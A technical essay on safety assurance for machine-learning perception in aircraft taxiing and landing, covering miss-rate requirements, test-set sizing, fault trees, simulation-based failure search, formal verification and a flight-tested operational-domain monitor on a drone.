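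P(no alert) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here k is the number of misses, and C(12, k) is the number of ways k misses can fall among the 12 images. For seven misses there are 792 ways, so the first and largest term is 792 × p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵.

At p = 0.124 the sum equals the objective, 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets 0.124 as the upper limit and requires the network to achieve 0.1, which leaves a margin. At 0.1 the sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective, which would also almost exactly meet the stricter per-flight version. The network may therefore overlook a visible sign in one image out of ten, and the system will still alert the crew to all but one sign in 20,000.

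The limit on p also depends on the confirmation rule. Under the same formula, requiring seven detections would lower it to about 0.08, and accepting five would raise it to about 0.17. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19, using a Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified. With their values, the binomial formula gives a 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign, twice the objective. Accepting fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely. Pai leaves out false alerts and admits that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

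In 2023, Dmitriev and colleagues assigned DAL C to a version of the runway sign classifier that could trigger automatic braking. DAL C corresponds to a major failure condition, for which the objective is 100 times as strict. With the same division of the budget, the limit on p would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. Halving the miss rate per image would therefore make a missed alert about 100 times less likely, assuming that the 12 images fail independently.

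### How many test images

Developers cannot know p exactly, but they can measure the share of misses on test images and calculate how far it may be from the truth. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the inputs:

P(|true miss rate − measured miss rate| > ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2ηε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two rates, and η is the number of independent test images. Pai sets ε to half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012, and requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.001. Solving for η gives

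η ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

If a network missed at most 10% of the signs in that many images, its true miss rate would be below 11.2% with 99.9% confidence.

Pai chose the 0.001 in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.001 is the chance that developers misjudge the network because of an unlucky test set, while the safety objective concerns how often a working aircraft gives no alert. Making them similar in size does not make one evidence for the other.

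The inequality is also pessimistic, as Pai notes, and halving the tolerance would take four times as many images. The usual normal approximation would need only about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 0.1. Neither formula works directly on training images, because the developers have already fitted the network to them. A bound for those images needs an extra term for the range of models that training could have produced.

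### What the derivation assumes about the airport

Several of Pai's stated assumptions exclude external factors. Pai assumes that the scene contains no other sign or object that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. The camera is also assumed to work normally, to be calibrated and firmly mounted, and to record the scene faithfully. Finally, Pai assumes that the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and that pre-processing adds nothing misleading.

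The assumption about confusable signs removes false alerts from the calculation. It is convenient but unrealistic, because airports have many signs and some are red and white like a No Entry sign. Pai proposes extending the method with a multinomial model, which can handle more outcomes than a hit and a miss.

Assuming that the camera records the scene faithfully excludes raindrops on the lens and probably glare, which can overload the sensor. The derivation still covers fog, because a camera in fog faithfully records a grey scene with a faint sign in it. However, it can account for the effect of fog only through p, the miss rate per image, which has a single value for all weather.

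### Pai's defence of independence

The result depends most on the assumption of independence, which Pai discusses at length and concedes is false. The images come from one video of one scene, taken moments apart. The network has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same image, so similar images tend to produce the same answer.

Pai still keeps the assumption because the binomial model is used only to set the requirements, not to verify them. Developers would have to test the finished component on realistic sequences of related images and could not use the binomial formula to show that it passes. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", because they follow mathematically from it. In this view, a network's behaviour can range from always right to always wrong, with random errors somewhere in between, so a network that does at least as well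 as the random model requires should meet the objective.

The point about verification is sound. If developers test the complete alert on realistic sequences and show that it misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, they have met the objective, whatever model they used to set the requirements. But the point about construction fails when the images are related. For example, a network could miss all 12 images of one sign in ten and none of the images of the others. Its miss rate per image would be 0.1, as Pai requires, but it would miss 10% of the signs, which is 500 times the objective.

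This network would fail Pai's full set of requirements, since one of them limits missed signs directly, but it would meet the per-image requirement. That requirement is still a useful training target, but meeting it doesn't show that the aircraft is safe. A developer can check how misleading it is by looking at how the misses cluster. If the images are independent and the miss rate is 0.1, seven or more misses should occur in about one sequence in 20,000. If they occur in one sequence in a few hundred, the images are clearly not independent.

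### Fog on one taxi operation in a hundred

A network does not need to be as odd as the one above to miss far too many signs. The figures in this example are invented and come from neither paper. Suppose that fog is present on 1% of taxi operations and that the aircraft passes one No Entry sign on each operation. The network misses the sign in 60% of images in fog and in 9.5% of images otherwise. Its average miss rate is

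0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.10

so it meets Pai's requirement. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each kind of weather, so that the binomial formula applies to each separately.

| | Other weather | Fog | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operations | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Miss rate per image | 0.095 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Probability of no alert | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.67 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |

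The system misses about 67 signs in 10,000, which is 33 times the objective, and nearly all the misses occur in fog. The only dependence between the 12 images is that they share the same weather. With these miss rates, the system would meet its objective only if fog were rarer than about 1 operation in 4,000. Fog might be that rare at some airports, but an airline could hardly rely on that across all its routes.

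Errors in different images may also be related when all the images are taken in fog. *The missing link* (2021), a template for arguing that perception in automated driving is safe, treats position errors caused by rain or snow in the air as independent from one image to the next. But if the car ahead has an unusually reflective surface, it treats the error as recurring in every image. At an airport, falling snow could hide a different part of a sign each time, whereas snow stuck to the sign would hide the same part in all 12 images.

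How long a network fails to detect an object can matter more than how often it fails. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with imperfect detection followed another vehicle. The length of the detection gaps affected the share of collision-free runs much more than the detection rate did. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short. For the braking system, a gap of 0.7 seconds would cover seven of the 12 images.

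Real driving data suggest that the invented fog is not exaggerated. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained a current object detector on many road images and counted how many people it found in different conditions. The results below cover the whole validation set and three of the conditions.

| Conditions | People in the images | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
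| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the figure for clear days, so it does not show the sharp drop in detection in fog. Pedestrians on a road are harder to detect than a large standard sign, so the percentages themselves do not apply to airports. The fog result is also based on 22 people, some of whom may have been in the same picture. Still, if the 22 cases were independent, a detection rate of 65% in fog would very rarely produce so few detections.

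### A limit for each condition

A developer can write a separate requirement for fog so that an average error rate doesn't hide its effect. *The missing link* does this by setting an upper bound on the error rate in each external condition and another on exposure to that condition. The ordinary case, with no special condition present, accounts for the remaining exposure. The template suggests weather bureaus as a source of data on precipitation, visibility and sunlight, with the warning that exposure varies with geography.

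Exposure can also depend on the hazard. Poor visibility from rain is more common when the road is slippery, according to *The missing link*, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate how often they occur together. The braking system has the same problem in rain, because the network detects the sign less reliably and the aircraft takes longer to stop.

In the invented example, operations without fog use 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the objective. The rest allows the system to miss about 1 sign in 60 in fog, as long as fog occurs in only 1% of operations. If the images in fog are independent, the network may miss the sign in up to 26% of them. If a regulator insisted on assigning fog a probability of 1, the limit would fall back to Pai's 12.4%.

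The 26% limit is still not safe on its own, for the same reason that 10% was not safe for all weather together. Fog varies in density, and the network could miss every image in the densest quarter of foggy operations and few in the rest. Its miss rate per image in fog would then be about 25%, which is within the limit, but it would also miss about a quarter of the signs, more than 12 times the objective. The requirement for fog should therefore limit missed signs, with the limit per image as guidance for the people training the network.

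The manufacturer could instead limit exposure by stating in the aircraft's manual that pilots should not rely on the warning below a given visibility, but pilots would then lose it when they most need help seeing signs. Applying the limit also requires someone to know the visibility on the taxiway, which may differ from the value the airport reports. The manufacturer would still have to include operations in fog denser than anyone realised when calculating exposure.

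### What the test set has to contain

Pai requires the 26,393 test images to come from a representative distribution. If fog occurs on 1% of operations, about 264 of them show fog. Hoeffding's inequality, with the same confidence of 99.9%, then gives a tolerance of

√(ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 264)) ≈ 0.12

A measured miss rate of 0.6 in fog could mean a true rate anywhere between 0.48 and 0.72. Across that range, the probability of missing a sign in fog runs from 0.33 to 0.91. The normal approximation narrows the tolerance only from 0.12 to about 0.10. A test set large enough to estimate the average miss rate to within 0.012 therefore gives little information about the miss rate in fog, which causes nearly all the missed signs.

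The developer can instead collect a larger share of foggy images than would occur naturally, then weight the results by how often fog actually occurs. Estimating the miss rate in fog to within 0.012 would take about 26,000 more foggy images, compared with 2.6 million images of all kinds in a representative sample. The weather in each image must also be labelled correctly. Herd and colleagues simulated labelling errors by moving detections from clear days into the fog category. Because that category had only 22 genuine cases, even a small amount of mislabelled data made performance in fog look noticeably better.

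The method also tracks how much evidence supports each figure. It starts every condition with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the real counts. The estimate for fog becomes 6 out of 24, or 25%, and the uncertainty score is 2 divided by 24, or about 0.08. On clear days the score is 0.0005. One truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, gives an estimated detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a simple count would give a rate of zero. The scores help a developer decide where to collect data. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each condition. If that assumption fails for fog, the condition would have to be split by density.

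The 2023 runway sign classifier shows how quickly conditions multiply. Dmitriev and colleagues required images from three airports in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, and in the morning, in the afternoon, at dawn and at dusk. They also specified three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. These make 1,296 combinations, so 26,393 images spread evenly would give about 20 for each. The requirements do not cover night or distances beyond 16 metres. That range suited the earlier system, but the braking system has to recognise signs from up to 85 metres.

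The images must also be independent. Twelve frames from one approach to a sign show nearly the same thing, and in the worst case they provide no more evidence than a single image. To collect 26,393 images, a developer would need 2,200 approaches if all twelve frames from each were counted, but 26,393 approaches if only one was.

With so many approaches, the developer might as well test the alert directly. About 34,500 independent approaches without a missed sign would show at 99.9% confidence that the system meets the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 15,000 at 95% confidence. This test requires no assumption about how successive images are related, but good systems often fail it. A system that misses 1 sign in 20,000, well within its objective, would have less than a one-in-five chance of completing 34,500 approaches without a miss. The developer would therefore have to plan a longer test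 that allows a few misses.

The direct test also becomes more informative when the developer divides it by weather. If the developer allots half the objective to fog, and fog occurs on 1% of operations, the system may miss 1 sign in 100 in fog. About 300 foggy approaches without a miss would show this with 95% confidence. The remaining weather would need about 30,000 approaches, because its share of the objective is 1 in 10,000. The divided test therefore needs about twice as many approaches as an undivided test at the same confidence. But if the airline starts flying to a foggier airport, the developer can recalculate the overall probability of a miss from the new frequency of fog, without repeating any tests.

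### Should model error be in the fault tree?

Pai reports that the recommended practice for fault trees assigns failure rates only to hardware. Pai instead enters the network's insufficient performance as a basic event, one of the causes at the bottom of the tree, and treats it mathematically like a part that fails at random. The justification is that a fault tree can work with any probability, and that a fixed network has a probability of performing insufficiently as long as the frequencies of its inputs are stable.

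Assigning a probability to a missed sign is useful because it is probably the most likely way for the warning to fail, and a fault tree without it would make the system look far safer than it is. This probability is also partly comparable to the failure rate of an electronic part, which depends on heat and vibration and which engineers quote for stated conditions. Pai similarly requires a careful description of the ODD and warns that p can drift if the surroundings change. Pai also calls for the ODD to include abnormal inputs, so that the failure probability covers robustness failures. A developer would then need to know how often those inputs occur.

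The objections are to how the probability is used in the rest of the fault tree. Electronic parts of the same type usually fail at different times on different aircraft, but when fog covers an airport, every aircraft there with the same network is likely to miss the same signs on the same morning. Unlike a failed part, which a mechanic can replace, the network would show no fault when inspected after the flight. The tree's AND gates also assume that causes are independent, as does the K-of-M gate that Pai uses to represent the 12 images. In the fog example, applying that gate to the average miss rate of 0.1 gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 6.7 × 10⁻³, about 130 times too low.

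Model error belongs in the tree, with a separate branch for each important condition. In the fog branch, an AND gate would combine the exposure to fog with the probability of missing a sign in fog. The developer would measure that miss probability on complete approaches, so the tree would need no assumptions about single images. An OR gate would join the branches for fog, darkness, snow and ordinary weather, and the analyst can divide the objective among them in the usual way.

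The analyst would also have to consider how fog affects the pilot, because the minor rating depends on pilots seeing the signs for themselves. Suppose a pilot overlooks 1 sign in 1,000 in ordinary weather and 1 in 50 in fog. With the invented network, the pilot and the system would both miss the same sign about 1.3 times in 10,000. Multiplying their average miss rates, as if they were independent, gives about 8 in a million, which is 17 times too low. An analyst may therefore have to rate a missing alert in fog as worse than minor. A major rating would make the objective a hundred times as strict.

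## Searching in simulation for the conditions that defeat a taxiing network

An analyst can give fog its own branch in a fault tree only after someone has thought of fog and found how thick it must be to cause errors. Engineers can look for that threshold by running the whole system in a flight simulator, varying the conditions between runs, and recording which conditions make it fail.

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues (2021) used a NASA program, SYSAI, to search in simulation for conditions that make Autonomous Center Line Tracking (ACT) fail. ACT steers an aircraft down a runway at low speed. It closely resembles TaxiNet, the experimental Boeing system that Fremont and colleagues had examined a year earlier.

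As in the runway-alignment system, a network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading, here from a single camera on the wing. A simple controller converts these estimates into a rudder command, which also steers the nose wheel. The X-Plane flight simulator supplies the aircraft, the scenery and the camera image. SYSAI sets the conditions, starts each run and receives the result.

The result is the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline during the run, and the run is safe if that distance stays below a threshold. In one experiment the threshold was 40 feet, or about 12 metres, so a run could count as safe even if the aircraft strayed eight times as far as the 1.5 metres that Boeing allowed TaxiNet.

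### How SYSAI finds a boundary

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. Varying two parameters in steps of 1% takes about 10,000 runs, and varying three takes about a million. SYSAI replaces most of these runs with predictions from a statistical model fitted to the runs completed so far. The model divides the range of conditions into regions and applies a simple rule in each. SYSAI keeps many versions of the model, and a prediction is uncertain where they disagree.

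SYSAI then scores possible next tests, giving high scores to those whose predicted result is uncertain and close to the safety threshold. It simulates the highest-scoring tests, updates the model and repeats, so the runs concentrate along the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

Finally, SYSAI fits a geometric shape to the boundary, which gives engineers something easier to read than a cloud of points. Many other methods use a box, with a separate limit for each parameter. A box would suit ACT badly, because an aircraft that starts to the right of the centreline is better off pointing left than pointing right. Take an invented boundary:

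|d + 0.3h| < 5

Here d is the starting offset in metres and h is the heading in degrees, both positive to the right. A start 6 metres to the right with a heading 10 degrees to the left is safe, because 6 − 3 = 3. The same offset with a heading 10 degrees to the right gives 9, which is unsafe. A box with equal limits to the left and right would include both starts or exclude both.

The method needs fewer simulation runs because it assumes that nearby conditions give similar results. It can therefore miss a small failure region far from any tested condition, and where the real boundary is irregular, the fitted one may be too smooth.

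### What defeated the network

He and colleagues first varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image. Each run covered 1,500 successive images and started from the same position. Large changes to either setting caused large deviations. The boundary between passing and failing runs was not a straight line, so an engineer could not set a limit for one setting without considering the other. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left onto the grass. In one, it never left the start because it had run out of fuel, which is a good reason to inspect failures before counting them.

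The team describes these settings as camera faults but also calls the low-contrast images foggy. The images resemble fog only partly, because real fog hides distant markings before near ones, whereas the experiment reduced contrast by the same proportion everywhere. An analyst therefore cannot convert the boundary directly into a visibility in metres.

Another experiment imitated a raindrop, an insect or dirt on the lens with a black square 10 pixels wide. The square made little difference in most positions, but it caused large deviations near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel.

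The success rate also varied with the time of day. It was high from about 9 am, the time of the training images, until 1 pm, then fell sharply, which the team attributed to the wing's shadow on the runway. Fremont and colleagues had tested the same explanation on TaxiNet by switching off shadows in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then succeeded, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

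The search varied the aircraft's starting position in two dimensions, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met its requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Retraining on images from the same range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions reached 83% and left the runway in 0.6% of runs.

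He and colleagues name wind and a wet or snow-covered runway as further conditions but report no tests of them. These conditions would need a different kind of analysis, because the network could estimate the position correctly while the aircraft slid off the runway.

### Likely sequences of small disturbances

SYSAI kept each camera fault constant throughout a run. In adaptive stress testing, the disturbance can change with every image, and a learning program searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Julian and colleagues applied this method to their simulated Cessna, which taxied at 5 metres per second and received one image per second. They counted a run as a failure if the aircraft moved more than 10 metres from the centreline.

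At each step, the program chose only the strength of the disturbance and the direction in which it should push the steering. Marabou, a tool for analysing neural networks, then found the pixel changes of that strength that had the greatest effect. The program therefore had to choose a single number instead of 128 pixel values.

The program learned from penalties. It received a penalty for each disturbance, and stronger disturbances brought larger penalties because the team assumed they were less likely. If a run ended without a failure, the program received a very large penalty, which grew with the aircraft's distance from failure. The program therefore learned first to cause a failure and then to make it as plausible as possible.

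With only two choices per step, the program found no failure when each pixel could change by 2.7% of the brightness range. At 2.8%, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps. At 3.5%, pushing constantly in one direction did not cause a failure, but the program found that turning the aircraft right and then sharply left did. When the team replaced Marabou with 5,000 random disturbances per image, also at 3.5%, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline, so random testing would have made this network look much safer.

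The disturbances caused failures by darkening the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and were most effective when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. This gives the designers a specific weakness to correct and suggests testing the network on taxiways with worn edge lines.

"Most likely" here means most likely under the team's assumption that disturbance strengths follow a normal distribution and are independent from image to image. The published scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range. The failure with the best score needed 11 successive disturbances of 4%, or four standard deviations. Under those assumptions, the probability of 11 disturbances at least that strong is about 10⁻⁴⁶, without accounting for the pattern of pixels the failure also required.

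This number is not informative about a real taxiway, where a shadow or a puddle affects many successive images. The method can rank failures under a stated assumption, but it does not measure how often they occur.

### What a proof can cover

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Formal verification can remove this doubt for a defined set of inputs. The engineer specifies the set and a forbidden output, and the software proves that no input in the set produces that output, returns a counterexample, or runs out of time before doing either.

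In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tried this on an Airbus prototype that labels objects as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. They wrote three changes to the image as formulas, where x is a pixel's original value.

| Change | New value of the pixel | Limit | Numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
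| Noise | x + n, with a separate n for each pixel | n between −ε and ε | 1,024, one per pixel |
| Brightness | x + b, with the same b for every pixel | b between −β and β | 1 |
| Contrast | μ + c × (x − μ), where μ is a fixed mean | c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ | 1 |

The team started with the 1,145 test images, out of 1,342, that the network had classified correctly. If the network withstands a strong change to an image, it also withstands a weaker one of the same kind, so about 60% of the answers required no further computation. Even so, the tests of noise and brightness exceeded the limit of 80 hours per image for 48 images.

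The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which the team found somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. But the comparison is uneven, because the verifier can choose the worst value for each of 1,024 pixels when it tests noise, but can adjust only one number when it tests brightness. Each proof also covers only small changes around one image, so it does not help with the 15% of images that the network already gets wrong.

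*VerifIoU* (2024) calculated how far a brightness change of 0.002 could shift a small network's estimate of the runway's position. At long distances from the runway, the guaranteed overlap between the estimated and true positions fell as low as 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match.

Shadows and fog are harder to write as formulas than pixel noise, because a shadow's position depends on the sun and the aircraft, and fog's effect depends on how far away each part of the scene is. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, note that most verifiers handle pixel noise but not changes to the scene. Those that handle both either alter the training or need a full model of how the image forms. Elboher and colleagues have since shown that an extra network layer is enough to handle uniform changes in brightness and contrast.

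Size is also an obstacle. For collision-avoidance networks, which take only a few numbers as input, Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

Researchers have tried to get around the image problem by replacing the camera with a second network that generates runway images for the taxiing controller, as in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The joined networks take only four inputs: the offset, the heading and two numbers for other variation in the image. This arrangement is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

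*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) measured how closely another learned camera model matched unseen images of taxiing and of a car's emergency braking. It then attempted verification only for braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open. A proof that relies on such a model covers only the images the model can generate, so it would not cover afternoon shadows if the model never produces them.

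### Simulated and real images

The tests involving SYSAI, TaxiNet and Julian and colleagues' controller all used X-Plane, and the networks were also trained on X-Plane images. A boundary found this way could be too generous if images of real runways differ from simulated ones in ways that affect the network. It could also be too strict, because a search for failures tends to find those caused by flaws in the simulated scenery.

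In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained runway detectors on images from five sources, including X-Plane, Microsoft's Flight Simulator and Google Earth. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had adapted to the way X-Plane draws runways. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. However, all five are synthetic or satellite-based, so the experiment does not measure how well the detectors work on real camera images.

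*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on real images from an Airbus collection, 200 taken by day and 200 by night. The researchers used 1,000 real daytime images for training and 10,000 simulated ones from a newer version of X-Plane, half of them set at night. The scores are average precision, out of 100, which rewards finding the runway and outlining it accurately.

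| Training images | Real images by day | Real images at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated only | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real and simulated, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Mixed, with an added step that aligns the two kinds | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Training on simulated night images clearly helped the detectors with real night images, which none of them had trained on. For daytime images, training on simulated images alone worked about as well as training on the small real set. This is more encouraging than Bougacha and colleagues' result for X-Plane, though the team suspects that its detectors benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs. Because the team scored the detectors only on real images, the table shows that simulated images are useful for training, but not how far a test score from the simulator would overstate performance in service.

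In *PASS*, which presents a simulator for landing research, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an error model can be wrong for real cameras even if the simulated scenes look realistic. They propose a measure of whether, for example, a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than real mountain or desert ones. They do not offer it as a certified safety threshold, and a scene could pass while its shadows were still wrong.

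A more direct check is to repeat the simulated test points in real flight, which Durand and colleagues suggest as a way to validate both the simulator and the boundary. A few points on either side of the boundary would be the most informative. This would be fairly easy for the shadow, because an aircraft could taxi on a sunny afternoon with a pilot steering and the network only recording its estimates. Julian and colleagues left tests on a real aircraft to future work.

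### From a boundary to a probability or a limit

The 9.1% of runs in which TaxiNet left the runway is not its failure probability in service, because an airline's flights would have a different mix of conditions. Fremont and colleagues sampled times uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm, put rain in a third of the runs and started the aircraft up to 30 degrees off course. A search that concentrates on the boundary distorts the share of failures even more, because it selects difficult conditions by design.

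Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, therefore separate finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. Only the first is possible without a model of how often each condition arises. To estimate the frequency, they weight each test:

Pr(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

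Here n is the number of tests, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it did not. The probability of condition xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in service and q(xᵢ) in the search.

Suppose a search makes 200 runs, half of them in low contrast, and 60 of the low-contrast runs fail but none of the others do. The raw failure rate is 30%. If low contrast occurs in 1 taxi operation in 1,000, each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimated failure rate in operation is 60 × 0.002 / 200 = 6 × 10⁻⁴. At an airport where low contrast is ten times as common, the estimate is 6 × 10⁻³.

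A hundred ordinary runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in ordinary conditions is below about 3%. Any much lower estimate depends on the statistical model's prediction that there are no failures between the tested points.

Durand and colleagues used this method on a network that detects runways during landing, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. After 33 rounds of three tests each, they estimated 5.8 × 10⁻³ failures per approach, 58 times the limit. They had deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant could do about a poor result. In 2023 they reported that the work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, which does not amount to FAA approval.

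Their estimate depends heavily on how often each test condition is assumed to occur. In their model, points more than 2 nautical miles from the runway make up about 18% of the test points, weighted by frequency, compared with about 4.5% in Moss and colleagues' model for a similar runway detector. If all the failures lay beyond 2 nautical miles and the failure rate there stayed the same, using Moss and colleagues' model would reduce the estimate from 5.8 × 10⁻³ to about 1.5 × 10⁻³. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the frequencies from flight records.

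The units also need care, as they did for the missed airport signs. The calculation gives the probability of missing the runway at one randomly chosen point, but the requirement is per approach. Every approach passes through every distance, so a detector that always failed at 3 miles would fail on every approach.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) goes further by calculating the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so the paper uses a separate table of errors for each. It combines each table with the steering and the aircraft's movement to get the probability of moving from one position to another in a single step, then repeats the steps to get the probability of straying too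 far.

They can also bound this probability for any order of bright and dark periods, so they do not need to predict how the light will change. However, the model has the same weakness as the binomial formula for airport signs, because it draws a new error at each step.

If the probability is too high, the applicant can turn the boundary into an ODD limit. Durand and colleagues suggest using their detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the requirement. The limit should leave a margin for errors in the boundary and in the simulator. Developers can strengthen that margin by training the network slightly beyond the limit. In Bougacha and colleagues' tests, a detector trained only within the ODD found 57% of the runways just outside it, while one trained both within and just outside the ODD found 95%.

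Distance makes a more convenient limit than image contrast because the aircraft can measure it without the camera.

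## Checking in flight that conditions are still within limits

A limit on distance, height or light protects an aircraft only if someone or something notices when conditions fall outside it. During operation, an ODD monitor compares current conditions with the ODD and, when they fall outside it, warns the pilot or withdraws the ML component's output. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew such a monitor on a drone in October 2022. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

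The drone stood in for an air taxi approaching a vertiport, a small landing site for such aircraft. Its ML component searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must not begin landing if the component finds any. If the component misses someone, the aircraft may land on them. If it reports a person who is not there, the aircraft has to wait or land elsewhere, which is safe only as long as another landing site is available.

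### A drone in place of an air taxi

The drone had six rotors and carried a computer that ran a small object-detection network on up to 15 images per second. The team trained the network on a public collection of aerial photographs and on pictures from its own earlier flights. Mannequins stood in for people. The team flew the same route twelve times, changing the drone's height and speed, the camera angle and the mannequins' positions, and recorded 6,993 images. This was a research trial, and nobody has certified the system.

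The team chose the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement.

| Condition | Operational domain | ODD | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight blurs the picture |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | The angle changes how much of a person is visible |
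| Position | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays uniform |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | Not listed | Not monitored |

The landing aid's ODD covers the decision to start landing, but its lower height limit excludes the last 20 metres of every landing. At a descent rate of 2 metres per second, those 20 metres take ten seconds, during which someone could walk onto the pad.

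### Turning limits into rules

Each limit becomes a comparison between a measured value and fixed bounds. Height takes the most work, because satellite navigation gives the altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, not above the ground. The software looks up the terrain elevation below the drone and subtracts it, so the rule is

20 m ≤ altitude − terrain elevation ≤ 50 m

The monitor checks speed and camera angle using the drone's measured velocity and attitude. It reports the drone's position as inside a zone, close to the boundary or outside.

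Rules can also involve time. The team defined a tube around the planned route and a timer that restarts whenever the drone comes close enough to the next waypoint. The timer showed that the drone took too long to reach the fourth waypoint and never came close enough to the ninth.

The team checked the height, speed and angle rules with RTLola, a framework that evaluates streams of sensor data against a formal specification. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) develops an RTLola specification for avoiding other aircraft. Engineers can analyse the rules before flight, which is one advantage over ordinary code. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) checked a specification for consistency and for the computing resources it would need, then translated it automatically into a monitor on a programmable chip. In the 2022 flights, Torens and colleagues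 ran the monitor and the network on one computer, deliberately leaving out the independent hardware that certification would require.

A "safety switch" combines the results of all the checks and treats the network's detections as trustworthy only if every condition is within its limits and the image resembles the training images. During the flights, the software drew the detections and the state of each limit on the video and sent it to an operator on the ground. In the design intended for a pilot, when a condition crosses a limit, the system removes the image from the network's input and turns on a warning light. A counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. These counts could also help with the in-service assessment that EASA expects.

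The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so crossing a limit did not change the drone's flight path. An earlier project with the air-taxi maker Volocopter had no automatic responses either. In its test flight, described in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station, and the team left automatic responses for later.

### What the limits did for detection

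After the flights, the DLR team labelled 587 randomly chosen images containing 684 objects to detect. The team then compared the network's results on all of these images with its results on the images taken within the limits for height, speed and angle.

| Measure | All images | Images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported people who were really there | 74% | 96% |
| Share of people detected | 51% | 87% |

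The improvement is large, but it depends on the mix of flights. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An operator who rarely leaves the ODD would gain much less. The comparison also changes height, speed and angle together, so it does not show which limits are worth having.

The monitor probably discarded few correct detections. If half of the mannequins were in images within the limits, the network must have found about 15% of the others:

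0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.51

Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the people, and no ODD monitor can reduce that figure without tightening the limits. The drone could hover and take more pictures, though misses in successive pictures may be related. The trial measured detection in images, not how often an air taxi would land with someone on the pad, so the effect on safety is still an inference.

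### Judging whether an image looks unfamiliar

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Every measured condition was within its limits, yet the images were blurred.

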